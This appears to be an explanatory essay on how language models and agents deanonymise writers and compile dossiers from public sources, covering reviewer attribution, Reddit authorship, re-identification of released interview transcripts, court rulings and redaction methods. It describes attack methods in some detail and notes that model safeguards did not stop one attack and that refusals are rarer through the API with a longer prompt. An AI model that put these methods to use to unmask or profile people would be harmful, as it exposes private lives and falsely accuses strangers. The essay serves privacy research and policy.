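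Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the ICML reviews. That figure allows for abbreviated first names and missing middle names; with exact matching it is 50.2%. Guessing at random among the 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time. Fable also did nearly twice as well on Reddit as Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, did badly throughout. Open-weight models came close to the best models at identifying the people behind interviews when they could search the web, so the gap here probably reflects what the model has memorised. Stronger open-weight models are available and might narrow it.

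### Why this isn't simple memorisation

The ICML reviewers' names were never public, so no model can have learned who wrote the reviews. To name a reviewer, a model must connect the review to other text by or about that person.

A model might guess from the topic, by naming somebody prominent who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 on 789 signed journal reviews, after removing those that the AI-text detector Pangram labelled as AI-written. The model named the reviewer 2.0% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% of the time when it saw the review itself. Topic matters more for identifying who wrote a paper. On 34 new papers, Opus named a co-author 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

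Reviewers can give themselves away by citing their own work. Fable correctly named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and in 17% of the rest. In other cases it combined weaker clues, much as Sweeney combined birth dates and postcodes. One reviewer for a Nature journal had described themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and discussed a specialist dispute over whether long-run economic growth makes countries happier. Fable combined these details with the review's British spelling and slightly non-native syntax and named the reviewer correctly, with a stated confidence of only 27%.

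ICML reviewers are unusually exposed, though, because they publish papers, mostly free to read online, and had about six years after 2020 to publish more before these models came out. The 21.4% rate for journal reviews is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary academic, although it rises to 39.3% without the reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-written. For the 90 reviews from Nature journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent, the rate was 78%, again without the AI-labelled ones.

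In the Reddit test, the right answer is a username, so a correct guess links an unsigned comment to a pseudonymous account, and somebody would still have to find the person behind it. This could hurt someone who keeps a second account for talking about an illness, if a model recognised her writing and named her main account. The test doesn't show how often that would happen, because every comment came from the account the model had to name rather than a second one. All the comments were also at least 200 words long, which is a lot for Reddit.

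### How far a guess can be trusted

Fable's stated confidence was usually too low. Across the four public sets it averaged 17.5%, while 27.0% of the answers were right. Fable stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and it was right on 87% of those. At the same cut-off, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right about 52% of the time. DeepSeek was right only 7% of the time, so its stated confidence is no use to an attacker.

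By this measure, 1,000 texts would give an attacker who used Fable about 217 right names and 33 wrong ones, a precision of 87% and a recall of 22%. As with account matching, the precision depends on whose texts are in the set. If a forum had only a tenth as many recognisable writers and confident wrong names stayed as common, 1,000 texts would yield about 22 right names and 33 wrong ones, so most of the accusations would be false. Nobody knows whether confident errors would stay that common among obscure writers. An attacker could also name fewer people wrongly by demanding more certainty, since only about 3 answers in 1,000 were both wrong and at least 80% confident.

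Repeating the question also helps. The team ran Fable five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same name every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those names (77%) were right. In the other 94 cases, the wrong user would have been blamed for the comment.

Models can also be used to plant false evidence of authorship. The team asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the community, and then asked Opus who had written them. Opus rated 166 of the users as familiar and could identify them from their real comments. For 45% of these users, it attributed at least one of the fakes to the person being imitated. Such fakes could mislead someone who trusts a model's attribution, whether or not they would fool a human reader.

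### Who the models recognise

The best predictor of success is how much of a person's writing is in a model's training data. AI companies don't publish that data, so Desai and colleagues estimated this by giving a model only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 92% of the stories and 78% of the journal reviews by authors it rated as well known, but under 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. For the ICML reviews, Fable's success rate was 76% at the top rating and zero at the bottom.

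Opus's familiarity rating also predicted which Reddit accounts it would identify better than more obvious measures did, such as the length of the posting record. In pairs of one account that Opus identified and one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time and the longer posting record about 78% of the time.

Writers worried about being identified can therefore ask a model how familiar their name is, though the answer is only a rough guide to their risk. In the sample of 565 Reddit accounts, Opus identified 166 of the 385 it rated as familiar (43%) and 31 of the other 180 (17%).

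Fable also named people more often when they had written more in public. It named 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same Reddit community over a year, 13% for users with 1 to 50, and 2% for those with none. The rate also differed between communities. It was 79% in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. For fiction, the team counted each author's ratings on Goodreads, a book review site. Fable recognised all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings, and 3 of the 71 by authors with no profile there.

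So practical obscurity still protects people who have published little, at least against this attack. The teacher who told a chatbot about her multiple sclerosis would probably be safe from it, unless she has a blog or a long posting history under her own name. But an agent that searches the web could identify her from her age, job and town, without prior exposure to her writing.

Being little known may protect a writer less when a model reasons for longer. Desai and colleagues tested models on 442 Reddit comments at different reasoning settings. For accounts that Fable rated as very familiar, accuracy stayed near 90% at every setting. From the lowest setting to the highest, it rose from 8% to 38% for accounts rated as a little familiar, and from zero to 8% for unfamiliar ones. The "little familiar" group had only about 19 accounts, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it suggests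 that a model holds more information about minor writers than it uses in a quick answer.

### Peer review with a list of suspects

ICML publishes a list of its reviewers, which someone trying to identify an anonymous reviewer could use to narrow the search. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the 3,672 names on the 2020 list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Reviewers could opt out of the list, so no method restricted to it could have scored above 84%. Fable therefore identified about nine in ten of the listed reviewers.

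During the review cycle for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a flaw in the reviewing platform exposed the people behind more than 10,000 submissions. Reports of attempts to bribe and intimidate reviewers followed. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) describes the leak and examines how much a reader could work out without one. Because large conferences often require people who submit papers to review other people's work, ECHO takes an anonymous review and looks for the reviewer's own submission.

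ECHO first ranks the candidate papers by 46 measures of similarity in content and style, and a language model then reads the top 20. Wang and Luo tested it on 298 signed reviews from a platform, with the names removed. From a median of 414 candidates, ECHO put the right paper first 34.6% of the time using a cheap model and 56.4% using GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.5% by chance.

These numbers look close to Fable's on the ICML reviews, but the task was easier. The right paper was always among the candidates, and there were only 414 submissions, while a big conference has thousands. ECHO also compares the review with authors' replies to their own reviewers. On this platform one person signed each reply, whereas a conference reply is usually written on behalf of all the authors. Even a correct match identifies only a paper, which may have several authors.

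In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) test a harder search, though it doesn't name anyone. Given one anonymous ICLR review, their program looks for others by the same person among a year's reviews, up to 75,501 of them. It uses embeddings to narrow these to 2,000, and then a model compares reviews in groups of ten, keeping two from each, until no more than 20 remain. The program runs these comparisons five times with different groupings and adds up the scores. In 28% of tests, at least one of the top five results was by the same reviewer, against 0.03% by chance. That is only 7 successes in 25 tests, with data from nine volunteers, so the true rate could easily be 14% or 42%.

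In double-blind review, reviewers also don't know whose paper they are judging. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether a model could pick a paper's author from five candidates, given the title and abstract. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, chose correctly 42% of the time when the other four candidates worked on similar topics, and 69% when they came from a random mix of fields. Twenty graduate researchers chose correctly 11% of the time on the harder, similar-topic version.

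People scored below the 20% that random guessing would give, so something about the task must have steered them away from the right answer. Their score is therefore a poor baseline for the model, which did about twice as well as chance. Gloire and Mitra also asked their models to name the author without a list of candidates, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Desai and colleagues got usable answers to that open question from models about two years newer.

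### Rewriting, deleting and refusing

A writer can ask an AI model to rewrite a text before posting it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of their texts while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon who had written the results. Opus's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the six researchers' reviews, from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% on papers. Rewriting helped well-known writers least: of 34 stories by authors Opus rated as very familiar, it correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. The team didn't test Fable on the rewritten texts, and it would presumably have done better.

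Wang and Luo's results help explain why rewriting is only a partial defence. They found that a heavy rewrite removed about 60% of the information about the reviewer in a review's style, but under 3% of that in its content. After the rewrite, ECHO ranked the right paper first for 20.5% of reviews, down from 34.6%. A faithful paraphrase keeps the reviewer's favourite methods and objections, and removing them would change the substance of the review.

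Having an AI write the whole text seems to hide people better. Fable named the signatory of only 3.5% of the journal reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-written, compared with 45% of those Pangram labelled as human-written. The two groups of reviewers may differ in other ways, and a journal that wants an expert's opinion is unlikely to welcome AI-written reviews.

Deleting old posts does not affect models already trained on them, but it might keep the posts out of later models' training data if nobody has copied them.

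Fable's behaviour shows that AI companies could make their models refuse to name authors. The team took 500 Reddit comments, weighted towards familiar writers, and asked it plainly which user had written each one. Through Claude Code, it refused 443 times, usually on the ground that it might name the wrong person. Through the API, it refused 77 times, and only 16 times with the team's longer prompt, which asks for evidence and reasoning. Commenters on *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that a later Claude model was worse than Opus 4.7 at naming authors, and suspected that the final stages of training caused the difference. If they are right, a company could weaken a model's ability to name authors as well as its willingness to do so. For now, refusals are rarest through the API, which anybody with thousands of texts to process would use.

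## Compiling a dossier on a person from public sources

Someone who posts only under her own name may still have things she would rather keep private. Anyone who knows her name can look for them in what she, her relatives, her friends and her employers have put online over the years. Such searches have mostly not been worth the trouble because the information is scattered and hard to find, a protection known as practical obscurity.

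In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the searching an AI agent can do. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Lermen and colleagues' experiments, in which a program tried to identify the people behind pseudonymous posts. In the new study, the agent starts with a person's identity and writes a dossier on their private life. The main harm is therefore exposure of what the person thought was hidden, although the agent also found an anonymous account that one volunteer had long used.

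The agent needs only a name and enough detail to tell the person from others who share it. It then searches social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, compares what it finds and tests its own guesses, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The databases include services that search old data leaks, so "public" here means that anybody can look the information up, sometimes for a fee, whether or not the person or anyone else with a right to publish it ever did. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems, and the researchers have not released its design.

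Much of the material in a dossier comes from other people. The teacher with multiple sclerosis may never have mentioned her illness under her own name, but her brother may have named her on a fundraising page for a charity run.

### What the agent worked out

One volunteer had been with a former partner from 2017 to 2019. The agent found signs that the volunteer's current relationship might also go back to 2017, and compared the two timelines. The volunteer confirmed the overlap and wrote that it revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". Neither date would have embarrassed anyone by itself, but together they revealed a secret, much as Sweeney's combinations of harmless facts revealed people's names.

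The agent worked out another volunteer's home address from his family's email domain, which was an abbreviation of the street name and house number. The volunteer believed his address appeared nowhere online. Someone who searched for their own address and deleted every page that showed it might still not realise that their email address revealed it.

Some findings were about people who had not agreed to take part. The agent linked one volunteer to her father, a colonel, though neither had written publicly about the connection. Another dossier described a father's disappearance from the family home, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know about. A third mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. The volunteers had given informed consent and the study had passed an ethics review, but a volunteer can't consent on behalf of a relative.

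### Against professional investigators

The team compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as their family, their romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services.

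The investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly after about four hours on a case, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that accuracy for $16. With an average budget of $70, its accuracy rose to 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

Seven people is a small sample, and the questions about each person overlap. An investigator who fails to find a spouse will probably also get the questions about the marriage wrong. The 55% and 78% could therefore be quite different with another seven volunteers. The difference in cost is harder to attribute to the small sample, since even at $70 the agent cost a quarter of what the investigators did.

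The investigators also couldn't interview neighbours, visit places or consult records that exist only on paper, and a client with a serious case would pay for more than four hours of work. These restrictions matter much more for whether agents can replace detectives than for mass profiling, because nobody would send a detective to talk to the neighbours of 10,000 people. At the rates in the study, answering such questions about 10,000 people would take one investigator about twenty years of full-time work and cost $2.84 million, compared with $160,000 for the agent.

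### How the volunteers judged their dossiers

In the other study, the team produced full dossiers on about 140 volunteers for about $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Of the volunteers, 89 read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire, rating the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The median reader was surprised by 11 findings. About 80% found at least one item that had shocked them, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese technology report, or that they thought extremely hard to find, according to Antipov. Only Antipov's version is about the agent's skill.

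The volunteers' median estimate for the same work was 30 hours of a person's time, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate. Another 12% doubted that a professional could do it at all. People can usually tell whether a statement about themselves is true, but most have never investigated anybody, so their estimate of the effort is little more than a guess. The trial with the investigators is much better evidence of what the agent saves. The two comparisons give similar ratios, 18 to 1 and 22 to 1.

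An overall mark is also only a rough measure of accuracy for a document as long as a short novella, so the team had the claims in 20 dossiers checked one by one. About 3% were false and another 2% or so couldn't be settled. The remaining 95% or so were correct, which is comparable to a precision of 95%. Yet 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. This is compatible with a 3% error rate, because at that rate a text with 120 separate claims will contain at least one false claim about 97% of the time.

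Some of the mistakes were funny, such as taking a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat to be the volunteer's sister. Others were serious, such as an unfounded suggestion that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm. If that share holds generally, a dossier with 250 claims would contain seven or eight false ones, about one of which could do serious harm. A reader who has already confirmed a dozen surprising facts is likely to believe the harmful claim, and in real use the subject couldn't object because they would never see the dossier.

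### Who volunteered

Of the 89 who answered, 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. About 50 others had dossiers but did not complete the questionnaire. The share among everyone profiled would be 17% if none of those others feared serious harm, and 54% if all of them did.

The 140 participants were also volunteers. People with the most to hide, such as someone who has fled a violent partner, are presumably the least likely to let researchers investigate them, so 27% may be too low for the public. Other results may be too high. The agent inferred time zones from the records that programmers leave when they change shared code, and at least one volunteer had written a research paper. If many of the volunteers were programmers and academics, they had left more public information about themselves than most people do, and the agent would find less about a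 retired bus driver with one Facebook account.

### Traits inferred from ordinary posts

An earlier study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), measured how much language models can infer from a person's posts alone. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income and location. GPT-4, the best model, matched the human labellers' answers on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, and the model infers the city.

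The models in that study chose from a fixed list of traits. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoProfiler, a system that collects a user's posts itself and records any personal detail it finds, including health problems and relationships. It divides the work among four agents, an arrangement borrowed from police profiling of offenders. One plans, one fetches posts, one extracts details, and one resolves contradictions and merges duplicates. The team reports that AutoProfiler works more than 120 times faster than human profilers, at less than a fiftieth of the cost.

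The researchers ran the system on 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. Two of them separately checked 1,000 of the inferred traits and accepted a trait only if both agreed. Every trait that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence passed. Because the users were pseudonymous, the checkers could judge whether the posts supported a trait but not whether the user had told the truth. The team also ran tests on 220 Twitter users whose details it could check against public information, though such users are a poor stand-in for people who are trying to stay private.

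For ethical reasons, Du and colleagues left out any step that would put a name to the profile. The account-matching methods supply that step, and Paleka and colleagues' agent starts from the name. Someone with access to all three could go from a username to a dossier on a named person.

A single post usually reveals much less than a long history. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 Reddit posts, and it chose the writer's correct age band out of five only 41% of the time. They then invited more than 250 people to try what looked like a new social network, where AI models wrote the other users' posts and replies. Sessions averaged 18 minutes, including questionnaires. Participants who agreed received a report of what a model had inferred about them. The inferences were more accurate for people who had been more active on the site, and were often right about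 people who described themselves as protective of their data. Most participants said they expected to think more carefully about their behaviour online. That may limit what they reveal in their own posts, but it would not have protected the volunteers whose relatives gave them away.

### Practical obscurity in the courts

Paleka and colleagues point out that courts have treated the difficulty of searching as a form of privacy. The phrase "practical obscurity" comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, in which journalists sought one man's criminal-history file from the FBI. Much of what such a file contains is on public record in courthouses and police stations, but the Court held that a single computerised summary was different from those scattered records, and that the FBI could withhold it.

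The main European ruling is *Google Spain* (2014), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. A Spanish man objected that a search for his name brought up a 1998 newspaper notice about a debt. Google had to remove the notice from the results for his name, although the newspaper could keep it on its own site. The court was concerned that a search engine lets anyone build a profile of a person from scattered pages that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the right to have results removed, for example if the person has a role in public life.

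The American mosaic theory concerns the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Police may follow a car across town without a warrant, because anyone could see it. Under the mosaic theory, recording every journey for a month can still be a search, because the whole record reveals habits, friendships and medical visits that no single trip would. Paleka and colleagues slightly overstate the position when they write that American courts accept this theory. In *United States v. Jones* (2012) the Supreme Court ruled against police who had tracked a car for 28 days, but on the narrower ground that they had physically attached a device to it. Five justices signalled in separate opinions that long tracking could itself be a search. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) went further and required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, though the Court kept the decision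 narrow.

### Whether the right survives cheap searching

In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because watching somebody for weeks was expensive and therefore rare. If that protection depends only on expense, an agent that does the job for $16 removes it.

The rulings give some reason for hope, though, because in each case technology had already made compiling easy. Computers had done this for criminal records, search engines for old newspapers, and satellite tracking for journeys. The courts responded by putting a legal duty on whoever did the compiling. A right of this kind can still protect people after compiling is no longer difficult enough to protect them.

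Legal protection depends on a court being able to find whoever compiled the dossier. The FBI, Google and the police all keep records and answer letters from lawyers. An agent's dossier is a private document, written once for one customer, so there are no search results to remove a link from. Removing the Spanish notice from Google's results wouldn't stop an agent that searched the newspaper's own archive. The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind an employer, an insurer or a former partner. European data-protection law binds a company that compiles dossiers, and normally obliges it to tell the people concerned within a month. But it exempts purely personal activity, and a person who never hears of the dossier can't complain about it.

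American law is also weak here because its test for a search depends on how much privacy people can reasonably expect. Once everyone knows that a stranger can buy a dossier cheaply, a court may decide that people expect less. Legal protection is therefore likely to be strongest against large organisations that regulators can inspect, and weakest against individuals with a grudge. Even governments are only partly covered, since the mosaic cases concern people's movements and a court could easily treat public web pages differently.

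Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the face-recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that matches a face and then searches for the person's possible addresses, employers and associates.

### Raising the cost again

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent with false information. He changed his birth year and home town on social media, adjusted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn and thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper. The agent noted in its dossier that he seemed to be deliberately obscuring his details. Only the girlfriend had any effect, and investigating her used about 5% more of the budget. This was a single trial, and the volunteer wanted his changes to be small and reversible. Bolder lies might work better, but few people would want to keep them up.

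In the questionnaire, 42% of the volunteers said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help. The rest presumably thought, rightly, that it depends, since a tenant checking a landlord and a stalker looking for an address may ask very similar questions. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to test new models for it before release, as they already do for hacking. Such tests would at least show how the price of a dossier changes between models. The researchers also favour legal limits, which would cover open-weight models too.

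## Transcripts and chat logs released without names

People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly, and a company that keeps those conversations may release them with the names removed. In August 2006, AOL, then a large American internet provider, released search queries in a similar way. It published three months of searches by about 650,000 users for researchers, replacing each account name with a number. Two New York Times reporters chose a number whose searches included landscapers in a small Georgia town and several people with the same surname, and traced them to a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL withdrew the file, but other people had already copied it.

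### Interviews with scientists

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In the 125 interviews with scientists, the AI began by asking them to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether the scientists could be identified from their answers. A model picked out 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work, and an agent with web search then looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked by hand the matches for the seven interviews that received the top rating, and accepted six. The seventh interview discussed a project that was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by an overlapping group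 of authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, and model safeguards did not prevent it.

A description of a research project can identify the people who did it, because hardly anyone else has done the same project. A scientist may mention a method, an unusual material, the size of the team and roughly when the work finished. Together these details form a quasi-identifier that can be matched to published papers, which carry their authors' names, much as Sweeney used the voter roll. The match can work even if the scientist doesn't use the paper's wording. A paper with five authors narrows the search to five people, and a doctoral thesis narrows it to one. Some scientists gave few details at first and supplied the rest when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions.

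Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on transcripts from 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the team judged nine of those names correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the academics' public profiles. If those judgements are right, the agent's precision was 82% and it identified at least 7% of all 125 scientists. Ko and colleagues identified six scientists with a different agent. Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, including those with office workers and artists, and counted 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking.

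None of these teams can confirm its count, because Anthropic did not publish the scientists' names. A checker can see that a transcript fits a paper, but not which co-author was speaking or whether a rival laboratory's similar project fits equally well. Missed identifications are harder to count, since nobody knows how many of the remaining scientists a better search would find. Writing to the suspected interviewees would settle some cases, but it would also tell them that someone had linked them to an interview, and some might be the wrong person. Wen and Li built synthetic interviews with known subjects so that they could check their results. The number of identifiable scientists should grow as papers that were under review in 2025 come out.

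The transcripts contain remarks that could embarrass the speakers. According to Li, some scientists doubted their own technical skills, some criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description, but by 8 January 2026 it had done nothing else.

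Consent is a much better defence than AOL had, but it is weaker than it sounds. Participants had to judge for themselves what would identify them, and few people would guess that an account of their last project could be enough. Anthropic hasn't published the full consent process. The script for the general workforce interviews included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

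### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT's users were not asked for consent when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over their conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for building AI systems with its articles, and other newspapers and a group of authors have brought similar claims. The newspapers wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to users to find out how often it reproduces their work. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million, according to the objection OpenAI (2025) filed in the federal court in Manhattan.

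OpenAI maintained that it had offered only to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over the relevant ones, but the newspapers asked for the whole sample. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in de-identified form, and in December she extended the order to the authors.

OpenAI's de-identification process removes names, contact information and numeric identifiers. OpenAI told the court that the process was not designed to remove private facts that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances and trading strategies. If the teacher with multiple sclerosis had typed her name, the process would remove it but leave her diagnosis and job, and perhaps her town.

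The logs go to the newspapers' and authors' lawyers and experts, not to the public, under a protective order that restricts what recipients may do with confidential evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that, according to the newspapers, these people had been bound by such terms for two years and had given OpenAI "zero cause for concern".

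OpenAI objected that the users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to speak. The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had any specific connection to their articles, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed finding those with agreed search terms and text matching, and using classifiers (programs that sort conversations by type) on the rest so that nobody on the other side had to read them. It also pointed out that the court had let the Times keep its staff's chat logs private. And it cited AOL, noting that the Times's own reporters had found the widow.

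Judge Wang accepted that the users' privacy interests were sincere, but found that production would place only a minimal burden on them. She relied on the fact that the sample had been reduced from tens of billions of logs, and on the de-identification and the protective order. She also held that every conversation was relevant, either to the newspapers' claims, if it reproduced articles, or to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on how people use ChatGPT.

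On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so the ruling doesn't show that Stein would have struck the same balance.

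OpenAI was right about the limits of de-identification, though it also had an obvious interest in keeping the logs from its opponents. If one conversation in a thousand held enough detail to identify its writer, the sample would expose 20,000 conversations. At Li's cost per attempt, running an agent on every conversation would cost up to $10 million, and a sensible attacker would spend less by first filtering out those unlikely to identify anyone, as Li did. The protective order is therefore the most important safeguard, because a lawyer who tried to identify users would risk their career for little gain. A leak or hack would remove that protection, leaving only the de-identification.

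In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, dating from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accused the company of two years of "making misrepresentations" about its ability to search its training data and logs. At the start of November the parties were awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

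### What each protection costs

Wen and Li tested several ways of editing a transcript before release. They used 143 of their synthetic interviews, each of which at least one model had identified before editing. The results therefore measure how much protection the editing adds. The share of ordinary transcripts at risk would be much lower.

| Editing before release | Characters changed | Average accuracy of 12 model set-ups | Best set-up |
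|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |

(Accuracy is the share of interviews whose subject the model named correctly.)

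Masking names is the usual practice, but it gave the least protection. The clues to a person's identity lie mostly in ordinary phrases that masking software leaves in place, such as a job title next to a project and a span of years. Because masking changes so little of the text, the text should remain useful to researchers. Heavier redaction can make it much less useful. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the newspapers in the copyright suit allege that OpenAI's 20 million logs arrived with so much removed that the court called them unusable. If so, the process may have removed both too much and too little. News articles are full of names, so a program that deletes names would damage the passages the newspapers needed to compare, while leaving a user's account of an illness untouched.

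Rewriting by a language model lowers the risk further but, as with the peer reviews, leaves the identifying substance in place.

False details worked best on average, but at least one of the twelve set-ups could still identify the interviewee in 99 of the 143 interviews (69%). Several models attributed contradictions between the false details and the rest of the interview to transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the interviews inaccurate, so a researcher studying how different professions use AI would be counting invented professions. Strangers are at risk too, because when a model had the right person in its search results but gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

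Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks, including the attackers' search queries, to choose which passages to delete. This gave about as much protection as false details without introducing falsehoods, but it removed more text than masking did and, by design, removed the most distinctive text. Wen and Li counted the characters changed but didn't test whether researchers could still learn what they wanted from the edited interviews, so how much usefulness the interviews lose is still mostly a matter of judgement.

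Publishing only aggregates, such as the share of conversations about health, avoids releasing any text. OpenAI did this for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, de-identifying a million messages and letting no member of the research team read them. But a classifier measures only what its designers thought to measure. It can count conversations about the news, but it can't show a reader how closely one answer follows an article. Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs it. The newspapers now accuse OpenAI of misleading them about what it could search, which makes it easier to see why they wanted the conversations themselves.

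Aggregate statistics can still expose someone if they are detailed enough. A table of diagnoses by town and occupation might show only one primary school teacher with multiple sclerosis in a town. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to published figures, so that any result is almost as likely with one person's data as without it. Including or leaving out one person can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a chosen number. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

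For a simple count in which each person adds at most one, the standard method of differential privacy adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 people who asked about multiple sclerosis, but it makes a count of one teacher meaningless, which protects that teacher. The method suits totals much better than transcripts. A company could train a model under the same guarantee and publish conversations the model generates, but the noise tends to wipe out rare details, which are often the reason for reading conversations.

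Controlled access leaves the text intact and limits who can read it. The protective order in the copyright suit is one example. Wen and Li are keeping the interviews and answers in their own test set private, and designing a service on which other researchers can run experiments. But fewer people can then check or reuse the data, and controlled access doesn't protect against the people who are let in. OpenAI quoted a 2010 appeals court ruling that threw out an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls, partly because a protective order could not undo the first disclosure to the other side. For long, detailed conversations, controlled access still looks like the best of these protections, since every editing method in the table either left most of the interviews vulnerable to at least one model or damaged their content.

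### When data without names is still personal data

The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, applies only to personal data, which is information about a person who can be identified directly or indirectly. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Pseudonymised data had long raised the question of whose means count, because somebody often keeps the key that links codes to names.

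In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments shared without their writers' names. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected the comments from shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, objected that the Board had never told the writers that Deloitte might receive their comments.

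The Court held that a comment expressing someone's opinion relates to that person, and that comments labelled with codes instead of names are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. They remained personal data for the Board, which could look up the names. For Deloitte, they were personal data only if it could reasonably identify the writers. But an organisation that collects personal data must tell the people concerned who will receive it, so the Board had to mention Deloitte either way.

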